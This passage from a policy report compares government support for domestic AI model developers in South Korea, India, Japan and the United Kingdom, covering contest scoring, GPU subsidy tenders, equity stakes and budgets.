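| Expert assessment | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User evaluation | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

A different team came first in each category. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 depended on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by the independent company Artificial Analysis, and 15 on tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean public body. No team scored more than 30 of the 40 points.

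Members of the public controlled 10 of the 25 user points. The ministry drew 200 people at random from about 1,400 applicants, checked them for conflicts of interest, and ended up with 185 voters. It excluded votes that gave one company the highest or lowest possible marks. Ryu said the public vote did not change who advanced.

Motif 3 scored 47 on the index, which the ministry said made it tenth in the world and the best model from outside the United States and China. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Ryu explained that Motif had excellent technology but did somewhat worse than the others on usability and applicability. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. It praised SK Telecom's for mathematics, Korean and large commercial deployments, and Upstage's for its integration with the web portal Daum and for work with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer.

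Some critics had suspected benchmark gaming, in which a developer tunes a model to the format or questions of a known test. The ministry asked the company Artificial Analysis to investigate. Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry left the issue out of the scores.

### Motif's objection

Motif filed a formal objection later that month. It asked the ministry to publish and explain the detailed scores, but said it wasn't trying to get back into the contest. It also asked what criteria the experts had used, and whether the users had known which company's model they were testing, since a familiar brand might influence them. It complained that a 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the contest.

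The ministry replied that the participating companies had agreed to the criteria and that it had announced them publicly. It said it had deliberately raised the weight of usability in the expert assessment from 10 points to 15 after the first evaluation, and that it was withholding individual scores because publishing them could harm the companies.

The ministry promised a decision within 15 days. Motif's elimination stood, and in October LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were still the only teams in the third round. But the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, partly conceded Motif's larger point on the day the company announced its objection. He questioned whether an evaluation system from a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI was changing every three to six months.

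### What the scoring rewarded

Motif's complaint about the four points shows how much depended on the choice of scale. The published numbers are consistent with the ministry dividing each index score by four, so that a perfect 100 would earn all 25 points.

| Team | Index score | Contest points if divided by four | Contest points if the best team gets 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 11.8 | 25.0 |
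| Upstage | 37 | 9.3 | 19.7 |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.8 | 18.6 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.8 | 16.5 |

Under this rule, even the tenth-best model in the world gets fewer than half of the points. The four teams would average about 9.4 out of 25 on the index, which leaves an average of about 13.1 out of 15 for the NIA's tests. The index was the harder test and was worth more points, but its scale kept the teams' scores close together.

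The gaps between teams' scores in each category decide a contest, regardless of how many points the category is worth. If Motif and LG scored the same on the NIA's tests, LG had to make up four points elsewhere. At most 2.4 of those could have come from the experts' scores, so at least 1.6 had to come from the users' scores.

If the ministry had instead given the best team all 25 index points and the others a proportional share, as in the last column, LG would have trailed Motif by 8.5 points on the index. LG's lead in the expert and user scores combined was at most 7.4 points, so Motif would have finished above LG and stayed in the contest unless LG was more than a point ahead on the NIA's tests. Neither scale is obviously right, but the choice between them may have affected the result as much as the judges' opinions of the models did.

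The other 60 points seem to have rewarded teams that could already reach many users. SK Telecom runs a mobile network and Upstage had a web portal to work with, but Motif had neither. Scoring this way is defensible, because a model that nobody uses does little for the economy, and benchmarks poorly predict how well a model works in an office. The ministry also presented the project from the start as a way to build an ecosystem, not just to rank companies.

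The case against this scoring is that the prize is mostly GPUs for training the next model, so the ability to train good models should count the most. Because the weights are open, a company with many customers can build products on a better developer's model, but having many customers is much less help in fixing a weak model. The ministry announced a target based on competition on scale, then gave much of the credit for things that belong to competition on values.

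### A second project, with state equity

The ministry was already planning larger support. Its proposed budget for 2027, which the cabinet approved on 1 September, set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of the class of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, the generation after the B200's. It also included 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data and 25 billion won for talent, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The total is 4.675 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion, which is probably why some officials and journalists give it as 4.6 trillion and others as 4.7 trillion. The GPU item comes to $285,000 per GPU, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and other costs.

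Ryu presented the plan to reporters on 2 October. The government would invest the 4.7 trillion won as equity, and the companies would have to match it with private money. The project should start in March 2027. One option was a special purpose company to bring together the country's best developers, as Nam reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

Officials gave several reasons. Ryu said the government and the companies agreed that competition had entered a different phase since April, when Anthropic previewed its Mythos model. The ministry had asked the contestants whether more GPUs and more rounds would close the gap with the frontier, and they had answered that the country would have to pool its resources. Bae told parliament in October that a frontier project was also necessary to respond to cybersecurity threats. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same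 argument for having access to the best models.

The goal is lower than the word "frontier" suggests. According to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with American companies. He thought that about 5 trillion won of public money and a comparable private sum could produce something close to the best Chinese open models. *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026) describes the goal more confidently, as surpassing the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, so a Korean model that only matched them would still be more than half a year behind.

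Even that may be hard. The public investment is about what Anthropic spent on compute in a single month of the third quarter of 2026, and Japan plans to put more public money into a single project. The spending gap with Chinese developers is smaller, because they have much less to spend than the Americans. But the Chinese developers have teams that have trained several large models, and they will keep improving while South Korea's project chooses a structure and waits for GPUs.

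### Why equity, and for whom

The ministry originally planned to give the frontier project to the two finalists of the existing contest. According to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, Bae explained to parliament on 23 October why the plan changed. The contest gives each company about 1,000 GPUs, while the new project would provide more than 10,000. The ministry feared being accused of giving excessive funding to favoured firms, so it decided to hold a new open call and to buy shares instead of giving grants.

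Buying shares partly addresses that worry. If the company becomes valuable, the public gets some of the gain, whereas a grant would leave all of it with the existing shareholders. The investment also gets a second review, from the state-owned Korea Development Bank. However, buying shares does not change how many firms receive money. If only one company is funded, state investment gives it as large an advantage over its Korean rivals as a grant would, and also gives the government a financial interest in its success.

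Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, raised a version of this objection at the same hearing. He described a company with 16 trillion won of capital, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, and warned that it could amount to a monopoly privilege. He also worried that companies might feel pressure to contribute. Private matching is a good test of investors' confidence in a project only if they are free to decline.

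Park also asked who had made these decisions. Bae had told the same committee on 6 October that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the president's office and the finance authorities, as 서 reports in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (2026). At the later hearing, he said that officials had kept minutes of some meetings but not others. He offered to let Park's office read the first draft of the budget, but not to provide a copy. Park said that draft had gone to the finance authorities on 29 May. These records are sparse for an investment of this size, which makes the eventual choice of recipients harder to defend.

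### Two projects at once

The existing contest will continue, with the third round running until the end of January 2027. The ministry expects to name the two finalists in mid-February. Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, describes the result as two tracks, one for frontier models and one for using Korean models in industry. Bae argues that many uses don't need a huge frontier model, and that a factory or a hospital may be better off with a cheaper, faster or more specialised one.

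Two academics doubt that the tracks will stay separate. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to switch to the frontier model once it exists. He wonders whether the older project would then have any purpose other than keeping a promise. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goals first, consider upgrading the existing models, and avoid paying twice for the same datasets.

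The point about data is fair, since two sets of Korean developers will need much the same Korean text. The point about users is less convincing. Most organisations that could use a frontier model can already rent a foreign one, so the smaller Korean models already have to compete with foreign models for customers. A slightly weaker Korean frontier model wouldn't change the smaller models' position much, unless public bodies had to use it.

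The ministry planned to open applications for the frontier project as soon as parliament passed the budget, about two months before it would choose the contest's finalists. An expert who had judged the contest said this timing was bound to confuse the companies. The finalists will not enter the frontier project automatically, and companies that never took part in the contest can apply. Ryu has said the ministry is considering giving the finalists some form of priority but doesn't want a sense of obligation to them to distort how it allocates the money.

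Ryu also admitted that the contest had stigmatised the companies that lost. Any contest with a highly publicised official verdict has this drawback. Naver and Motif failed a national test in front of their customers, whereas a venture capitalist turns companies down privately. Naver, at least, is large enough to withstand the stigma. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon criticised the change of course, writing that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the government designed the contest and that a strategy had been missing.

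### The budget vote

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026). Total spending is 825 trillion won, 13.3 per cent more than the original 2026 budget, and a semiconductor boom is providing much of the extra tax revenue.

The money for the frontier project comes from a new Future Response Fund, which the government designed to smooth out tax revenue and make long-term investments. Unlike an ordinary subsidy programme, the fund can make loans and buy shares. It was the most disputed item in the budget. The two main parties agreed to create it but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. They also reduced the share of its spending plan that the government can change on its own from 30 to 20 per cent, as 조 reports in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실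 심사'* (2026). The smaller Rebuilding Korea Party complained that the committee review of the fund had nearly stopped and that the leaders of the two big parties had settled the matter in private.

The frontier project seems to have been unaffected by the cuts. According to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026), the ministry's AI budget stayed at the proposed 9.4 trillion won, about 85 per cent more than in 2026, and 4.6 trillion won of it is for the GPUs, data and talent needed for a top-tier model. In October, the ministry planned to choose the companies in February at the earliest. That leaves little time for the bank's financial review, which Ryu himself expected to be slow.

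The people 김 interviewed were more worried about customers than about the budget. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to be the first customer of Korean AI companies, because start-ups with no previous sales have trouble finding a first private buyer. He argues that ministries should buy commercial services and mostly avoid building their own public chatbots. He also wants the government to publish its GPU allocation rules early and reserve some GPUs for small companies and universities. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI company ThinkforBL, said the government should correct any gaps that result from concentrating the budget on a few recipients.

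The government is already a customer in one large scheme. Its "AI for Everyone" programme has 250 billion won ($185 million) in the 2027 budget proposal to offer the whole population chatbots and AI agents that run on Korean models. In August the government chose three consortia to provide them, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT. Part of the money will go on renting about 2,000 B200 GPUs, which officials think can serve 10 million users a day. The programme's budget is six times what the GPUs for one contest team cost over six months, and it creates some demand for Korean models, which was the weak point of competition on values. It also gives SK Telecom a second source of public support while the ministry is still judging its model.

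### Whether this is still light support

The contest itself is a light form of support. It combines computing access with a prize, the state owns none of the contestants, and the losers can sell in the same market as the winners. The ministry has used more discretion than a voucher scheme would allow, especially in January, when it disqualified one team and created a new way for another to enter. But the sums are small, and a company can stay out of the contest and rely on private funding.

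The frontier project is harder to classify because many of its terms are undecided. If private investors match the state's 4.7 trillion won and everyone pays the same price for shares, the state will own half of the company. On Park's figures, 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, it will own about 31 per cent. Existing developers might also contribute models and staff in return for shares, which would reduce the state's holding further. A holding well below half could qualify as a minority stake.

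The number of recipients matters more than the percentage. If two or three developers share the GPUs, the project is a bigger version of the contest, with shares instead of free computing. If the ministry puts everything into one special purpose company, that company will have at least ten times as many public GPUs as a contest team, an owner that can also give it government contracts, and most of the country's best AI engineers. The state would then have a national champion, even though it had held an open call and bought only a minority of the shares. The market would not be protected, since foreign models would still be on sale, but other Korean developers would have a much harder time.

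The Public Growth Fund is another source of public money for developers. The government launched it in late 2025 to provide 150 trillion won of state and private money over five years to AI and other industries, such as batteries and biotechnology. It provided more than 8 trillion won of investment and other finance to AI-related firms up to November 2026 and plans more than 10 trillion won for AI-related sectors in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). That is more than twice the frontier project's public budget, though it covers far more than model developers. A start-up like Motif could in principle raise money from the fund without winning a contest, but it would still compete for engineers and customers with a company that the government partly owns and has publicly promised to make a success.

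## India and Japan's subsidised computing for many developers

India and Japan began by helping many developers at once, whereas South Korea planned to narrow its support to two. India assembled a shared pool of GPUs that private companies own. Japan subsidises the computing that developers rent from commercial cloud providers. Both governments have since shifted more of their funding to larger projects.

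### A public pool of private GPUs

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, or about $1.1 billion. Its main tool is the GPU pool. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a release from the IT ministry, explains how the first tender worked:

1. Cloud and data-centre companies bid an hourly price for each type of GPU and each length of rental.
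2. The lowest bid sets the price for that type. The company that made it enters the pool first, and the others can join if they match it.
3. The mission decides who may rent. Start-ups, small firms, researchers and public bodies are all eligible.
4. The mission pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill.

Nineteen companies applied and ten qualified. They included Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, which belong to two of India's largest business groups, and specialists such as E2E Networks and Yotta.

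The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that the bids averaged 115.85 rupees ($1.35) per GPU-hour, 42 per cent below market prices. The table shows some of these bids and the results of a second tender, which the Ministry of Electronics & IT reported in *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). All prices are in rupees per GPU-hour for on-demand use, and the last column assumes the full 40 per cent subsidy.

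| GPU | Market price | Lowest bid, January 2025 | Lowest bid, May 2025 | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 480 | 170 | 153 | 92 |
| NVIDIA H100 PCIe, in a set of eight | 1,401 | 1,246 | 251 | 151 |
| NVIDIA H200 SXM | 645 | 140 | 140 | 84 |
| NVIDIA B200 SXM | – | – | 323 | 194 |
| AMD MI300X | 378 | 210 | 168 | 101 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 110 | 64 | 58 | 35 |

The market prices are published list prices, and the advertised discounts are not very reliable. The ministry's January table lists a single H100 PCIe at 378 rupees but the same GPU in a set of eight at 1,401. In the bids, the H200 cost less than the H100, although it is a better chip. CyFuture won many categories in the second tender by bidding exactly 10 or 20 per cent below the January price, which suggests that it based its bids more on the last published price than on its own costs. Repeating the tender still clearly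 helped, as the price of the H100 set fell by four-fifths in four months.

Officials usually quote a single price of 65 rupees an hour, which Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026) describes as nearly a third of the global average cost. That is close to the average bid after the subsidy, but the average includes many weaker chips, and the H100s needed to train a large model cost more.

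Even so, Indian computing is cheap. The lowest on-demand bid for a B200 was about $3.80 an hour before any subsidy, whereas the South Korean contestants' B200s cost just under $7 an hour by their ministry's estimate.

### How big the pool is

The IndiaAI Mission originally aimed for 10,000 GPUs, and by May 2025 suppliers had offered 34,333. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports that about half of those offered were running in June 2025. Two suppliers, Jio and CtrlS, had not yet deployed any of theirs and pointed out that their deadline was in August.

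The pool reached about 38,000 GPUs by early 2026, but a later rise to 62,000 is doubtful. On 17 February the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised another 20,000 within a week, and the consulting firm BCG writes that the government added 24,000 in early March, for a total of 62,000. But NewKerala's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026) still gave the lower number on 25 March, and the IT ministry gave it again in October, in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. The larger figure probably includes GPUs that the government had announced but suppliers had not yet provided.

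American firms supplied all 38,000 of the IndiaAI Mission's chips, according to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026). The mission will also benefit from a supercomputer that G42, an Emirati technology group, agreed to build in India with Emirati money and American chips. The supercomputer will operate under Indian rules, including the requirement to store data in the country.

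### Too few customers

By October 2026, India no longer lacked GPUs. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that, according to a senior official, Indian demand was too low. The government was therefore likely to encourage suppliers to rent their GPUs to customers worldwide at commercial rates.

This affects who gains from the subsidy. In China, GPUs were scarce, so their owners could capture part of a voucher's value by charging higher rent. In India, suppliers with idle machines have little reason to charge more than the tender price, so renters probably keep most of the subsidy. The suppliers are struggling because they bought GPUs and agreed to low prices in the hope of customers who mostly haven't come.

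The government plans to take over much of that risk. In a new tender for 10,000 GPUs, it will buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and pass it on to start-ups and researchers as they apply. The official who explained this used prices of 168 rupees an hour for an AMD MI300X and 57 for an Intel Gaudi 2. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years provide 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost 74 billion rupees at the first price and 25 billion at the second, compared with the mission's original budget of 104 billion. Users will pay back part of the cost, but only for the hours they rent.

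Five years is also a long time to commit to a chip. If chips keep improving at the rate Epoch AI finds, new GPUs will, after four years, do about five times as much work per dollar as the original ones. By then the government could be paying well above the market price for old machines that few people want.

### How India chooses its model developers

It is fairly easy to get approval to rent a GPU, and the mission had approved 190 projects by March 2026. It is much harder to be selected to develop a national foundation model. When the ministry called for proposals in January 2025, it said it would judge teams on their ability, technical plan, schedule, likely uses, legal compliance and finances, and that models must use Indian datasets. Developers could get grants and computing credits in instalments as they reached milestones, or equity investment by mutual agreement.

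The ministry accepted proposals on a rolling, first-come, first-served basis. This suits developers that are ready early, but it makes proposals hard to compare, because officials approve early ones without knowing what will arrive later.

By the end of April 2025 the ministry had received 506 proposals. It chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, on 26 April, and three more start-ups in May. Soket AI was to build a language model of 120 billion parameters, the same size as Sarvam's. Gnani AI was to build a voice model of 14 billion parameters, and Gan AI a text-to-speech model of 70 billion. According to the government's press bureau, PIB, the number of developers chosen had reached 12 by February 2026. The later choices include Tech Mahindra's Maker's Lab, the analytics company Fractal, and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

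Unlike in South Korea, the selected teams don't face elimination rounds. A team that misses a milestone can lose an instalment, but it doesn't have to beat the other eleven.

### What Sarvam received

At first, most of the IndiaAI Mission's GPU subsidy went to one of the twelve developers, Sarvam. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* reports that Sarvam got 4,096 H100s for six months. The computing cost 2.47 billion rupees ($29 million), of which the subsidy covered 987 million. Around that time, the mission had paid out only about 1.12 billion rupees in GPU subsidies in total, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Sarvam's GPUs equalled nearly a quarter of all those that suppliers had installed by June 2025.

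The total works out to about 139 rupees per GPU-hour, the lowest bid for a six-month rental of the H100 SXM in the first tender. South Korea's six-month support for each team has a similar value but provides only about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs are a newer, faster generation, but they are not four times faster.

It isn't clear who paid for the other 60 per cent of Sarvam's computing. The TICE figures imply the standard 40 per cent subsidy, but Outlook Business quotes a person familiar with the scheme as saying that developers of foundation models get 100 per cent.

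The state's shareholding may explain the difference. Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must later convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that officials expected them to become 1 to 2 per cent of the company in its 2026 funding round, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. *MeitY may seek equity in exchange for subsidised GPU access* reports that the ministry had earlier considered taking 2 to 4 per cent of each start-up that received GPU grants, and that some investors had worried about conflicts of interest.

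At mid-2026 exchange rates, 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam was worth roughly 1.4 to 2.8 billion rupees. The 987 million rupee subsidy would have bought less than 1 per cent, the remaining 1.48 billion rupees of the bill just over 1 per cent, and the whole bill about 1.75 per cent. The state therefore quite possibly paid the whole bill and treated at least the unsubsidised part as an investment. If so, Sarvam paid no cash for its computing, and the state could recover half or more of its spending, at least on paper. Such a small holding gives the government hardly any control, which makes it one of the lightest forms of equity support.

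The public also gets access to the models. The ministry announced Sarvam's and Soket's as open-source projects, and Sarvam promised to release its models under permissive licences.

### The models

Sarvam kept the promise. In February 2026 it presented two mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and in March it published their weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model uses about 10 billion parameters at a time. Both were a big step up from Sarvam's earlier models, a 2-billion-parameter one from 2024 and a 24-billion-parameter one from 2025 that it had fine-tuned from a model by the French developer Mistral.

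Both new models are meant to serve India's 22 official languages. To test them, Sarvam gave its own and other models the same prompts in these languages and had another AI model choose the better answer. It reported that the 105-billion-parameter model won about 90 per cent of the comparisons. This is good evidence that the training worked, but Sarvam designed the test itself and the rivals were mostly open models of similar size. An Indian company choosing a chatbot can also buy the best American one, and the result is of little help in making that choice.

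BharatGen's models are smaller. Param-1, released in 2025, has 2.9 billion parameters and works in Hindi and English. Param2, released in February 2026, has 17 billion and covers the 22 languages. The government nonetheless has greater ambitions for BharatGen than for any of the start-ups. In September 2025 it announced 9.9 billion rupees for the consortium, with the eventual goal of building a trillion-parameter model. That is nearly a tenth of the mission's budget and four times the cost of Sarvam's GPUs. India too has therefore moved from many small allocations towards a large one, although this recipient is an academic consortium.

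What Sarvam did with its GPUs bears on whether more of them would have helped. If all 4,096 had run for 180 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could have done about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. By the same rule of thumb as for A.X K1, training the larger model on its roughly 12 trillion tokens took

6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

which is about 3 per cent of that. Experiments, later training stages and the smaller model account for some of the rest, and GPUs that arrive late or sit idle between runs account for more. But a team that needs 3 per cent of its computing for its main model is probably short of other things, such as data, experienced staff and time.

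### Sarvam's Chinese models

Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026, including $150 million from the Indian IT company HCLTech, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). In August it raised a further $75 million from investors including NVIDIA, as Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*.

In November, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for businesses on GPUs in India and charges by the token. It offers Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma, and Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) calls the company the poster child of India's AI effort, and many people objected to it selling Chinese AI.

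Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, replied that Token Factory runs on privately funded GPUs. He said Sarvam had used its subsidised allocation to train its own models, and that the allocation ended in March. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said on 25 November that he saw no contradiction between the two businesses and, based on what the company had told the government, no misuse of public support.

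The critics have a point about what the service reveals, since a developer that believed its own model was good enough for most Indian businesses would have less reason to offer them five or six others. But Token Factory is very close to the cheap hedge that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, because no foreign government can switch off a copy of Kimi on a server in India. For security of supply, a domestic company's ability to run the best open models at scale may well be worth more than another model of its own.

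Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame the government more than the company. They think India has picked a few firms to support without creating the industry those firms need around them, from inference providers to application developers, and that this explains Sarvam's choices. The idle GPUs support their view, as does the funding of the other selected start-ups. Most have raised only a fraction of Sarvam's money, according to Telecom Live's *AI mission startups face funding gap*, so government selection evidently does not persuade investors on its own.

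### Japan's GENIAC

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and its research funding agency, NEDO, launched GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, in February 2024. The programme subsidises the computing that developers rent from cloud companies, including American ones such as Google and Amazon. It has no public pool of computing and no national price for a GPU-hour. METI also brings developers together to share what they learn, and introduces them to possible customers and owners of data.

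Ten developers took part in the first round, which lasted about six months. METI selected 20 projects for a second round in October 2024 and 24 for a third in July 2025. Each round is a new competition. Stockmark, a start-up that builds AI for businesses, has won support more than once but had to apply each time. A developer that does badly can therefore lose its support without the public verdict that stigmatised the losers in South Korea.

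The first round produced several large models that Japanese teams trained from scratch:

- **PLaMo-100B**, from the AI company Preferred Networks, has 100 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens. The company reported that it was competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4 on Japanese tasks.
- **Stockmark's model** also has 100 billion parameters but learned from only 910 billion tokens of Japanese and English.
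- **LLM-jp-3**, from the National Institute of Informatics, has 172 billion parameters. GENIAC supported the early part of its training. The institute reported that it did better than GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests.
- **Tanuki-8x8B**, from a University of Tokyo laboratory, is a smaller mixture-of-experts model.

Preferred Networks matched GPT-4 on Japanese more than a year after GPT-4 came out, and GPT-3.5 was even older. The models were therefore behind the frontier even in their own language, though PLaMo-100B was not far behind. Training PLaMo-100B took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than Sarvam's larger model needed and a little over half as many as A.X K1 needed.

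In later rounds METI supported more specialised work, such as Turing's models for self-driving cars and Ricoh's for reading business documents. These developers compete on values in a broad sense, since a company with the best model for reading Japanese business documents doesn't need the best general model in the world.

Some participants have done well commercially. Preferred Networks sells newer versions of PLaMo, and Japan's Digital Agency chose its translation model for the AI system that civil servants use. Sakana AI, another first-round participant, reached a valuation of about $2.65 billion in November 2025. However, it had already attracted large private investors, so only a little of its success can be attributed to GENIAC.

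### Japan's single large project

In December 2025 the Japanese cabinet approved a draft budget for the 2026 financial year that allotted METI 387.3 billion yen (about $2.5 billion) for domestic foundation models, the data for them, and AI that controls robots and other machines. The ministry's wider plan was to provide about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years.

Most of this was not for expanding GENIAC. Japanese newspapers reported that month that the government planned to support a new company that SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others would set up with about 100 engineers. The company would build a model with about a trillion parameters and offer it to Japanese firms, which could adapt it for uses such as factory robots.

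A trillion yen is nearly twice the public money in South Korea's frontier project, but it is spread over five years. Anthropic spent about as much on compute in two months of the third quarter of 2026. Robotics may be a better reason for the project than building a trillion-parameter model. Japanese manufacturers have factories full of machines and data on how those machines work. American AI companies can't easily get that data, so a somewhat weaker model could still be the most useful one in those factories.

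The new company also moves Japan towards heavier support. GENIAC left the choice of models to dozens of developers, whereas a single company with this much public money would be a national champion, for the same reasons that a single South Korean company would be.

### One large allocation or many small ones

Programmes like GENIAC and the IndiaAI Mission are usually criticised for dividing computing among so many developers that none has enough for a frontier model. This is true, but all the computing together would not have been enough for even one developer to build one.

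Suppose India had given a single developer all 38,000 GPUs for six months. Even if every GPU had been as good as an H100, together they could have done about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the same 40 per cent of peak speed. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, an American frontier model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, so the entire national pool could have provided about half of the computing for one frontier model of 2025. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the share for a 2026 model would be about a tenth. BCG makes a similar comparison with Microsoft, which reportedly bought 485,000 GPUs of the H100's generation in 2024.

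Giving Sarvam the whole pool would still have brought some gain. The pool is a little over nine times Sarvam's allocation, and on the assumptions behind the earlier estimate of China's lag, nine times the computing is worth about seven months of progress. An Indian model seven months less out of date would be a real improvement, but every other start-up and university would have got nothing from the pool for half a year. Sarvam's use of its existing GPUs also suggests that it would have struggled to use nine times as many well.

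India didn't face this choice for long. When Sarvam had nearly a quarter of the installed GPUs, giving more to one developer meant giving fewer to others. By October 2026 much of the pool was idle, so the government could have given its best developers more GPUs without taking any away from others. The remaining limits were how much the state would pay and how much computing the developers could use.

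The case for spreading subsidised computing across many developers depends on skills and local models, and skills are the stronger argument. Since early 2024, India and Japan have between them gained at least half a dozen teams that have trained a large language model from scratch, and engineers who have done it once can do it again elsewhere in the country. A government also cannot easily know in advance which teams will be good. Few people would have expected Motif to succeed in South Korea, and a programme with 24 recipients is more likely to include such a team than a programme with one.

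The need for local-language models is a weaker argument for paying developers to train from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning an open-weight model for a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, while Sarvam's computing alone cost $29 million. Fine-tuning is usually better value if the aim is only a model that works well in Tamil or Japanese, and the results improve whenever someone releases a better open model to start from. Speech is a partial exception, because many Indians would rather talk to a phone than type, and foreign developers have less reason to collect recordings of smaller languages.

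Another drawback of spreading subsidised computing across many developers is that a six-month grant is enough to train one model, but a developer needs customers to pay for the next. India gave its developers access to some of the cheapest GPUs in the world, yet the most successful of them soon needed to sell DeepSeek alongside its own models. Japan does somewhat more to help developers find customers, by matching them with users and adopting PLaMo in government.

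## The United Kingdom as investor and customer

A developer that has used up its free GPUs needs investors and customers, and the British government is trying to be both. In April 2026 it launched the Sovereign AI Fund, which buys small stakes in AI companies. In June it promised to buy new kinds of AI chip before they were on the market, and in August it opened a competition for public contracts.

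### The Sovereign AI Fund

The fund started with £500 million ($675 million) and works like a private venture capital fund, in which investors called limited partners put up the money and professional managers choose the companies. Here the taxpayer is "effectively the limited partner", according to Boardwave (2026), a network for software executives. The fund began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its parent appears to be a state company that, according to the government's page on *British Technology Investments Ltd*, also invests through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The chair, James Wise, is a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital. The managers have delegated authority so they can invest as quickly as private funds do.

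Published figures for the largest possible investment differ. The fund's website, which uses the name Sovereign AI, gives a range of £1 million to £10 million, while Boardwave gives a cap of £20 million. DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* calls £1 million to £10 million typical but adds that circumstances vary, so £20 million is probably the limit for exceptional cases. Outsiders cannot check this because the fund treats individual sums as commercially sensitive.

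The fund usually joins a start-up's seed or Series A round, the early rounds in which it sells shares to professional investors, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). It also offers several things that private investors can't:

- up to a million GPU-hours on public supercomputers, for companies that do AI research in the UK and need a lot of computing;
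- ten paid visas for research staff, with decisions within one working day, as Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) sets out;
- legal fees for foreign start-ups that want to become British companies, according to Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* (2026);
- grants for shared assets such as datasets and automated laboratories.

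In exchange, the fund can take a right of first refusal over a company's next funding round, according to *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the law firm Travers Smith. This gives it the chance to invest before others do. *Sovereign AI Fund*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports five such deals.

By early December 2026 the fund had bought shares in at least seven companies.

| Company | Work | Announced | Funding round |
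|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Combining different kinds of chip | April | – |
| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns without imitating human data | April | – |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug discovery | May | – |
| CuspAI | New materials | July | – |
| OLIX | AI chips | August | Over £100 million |
| Fractile | AI chips | November | Over £500 million |
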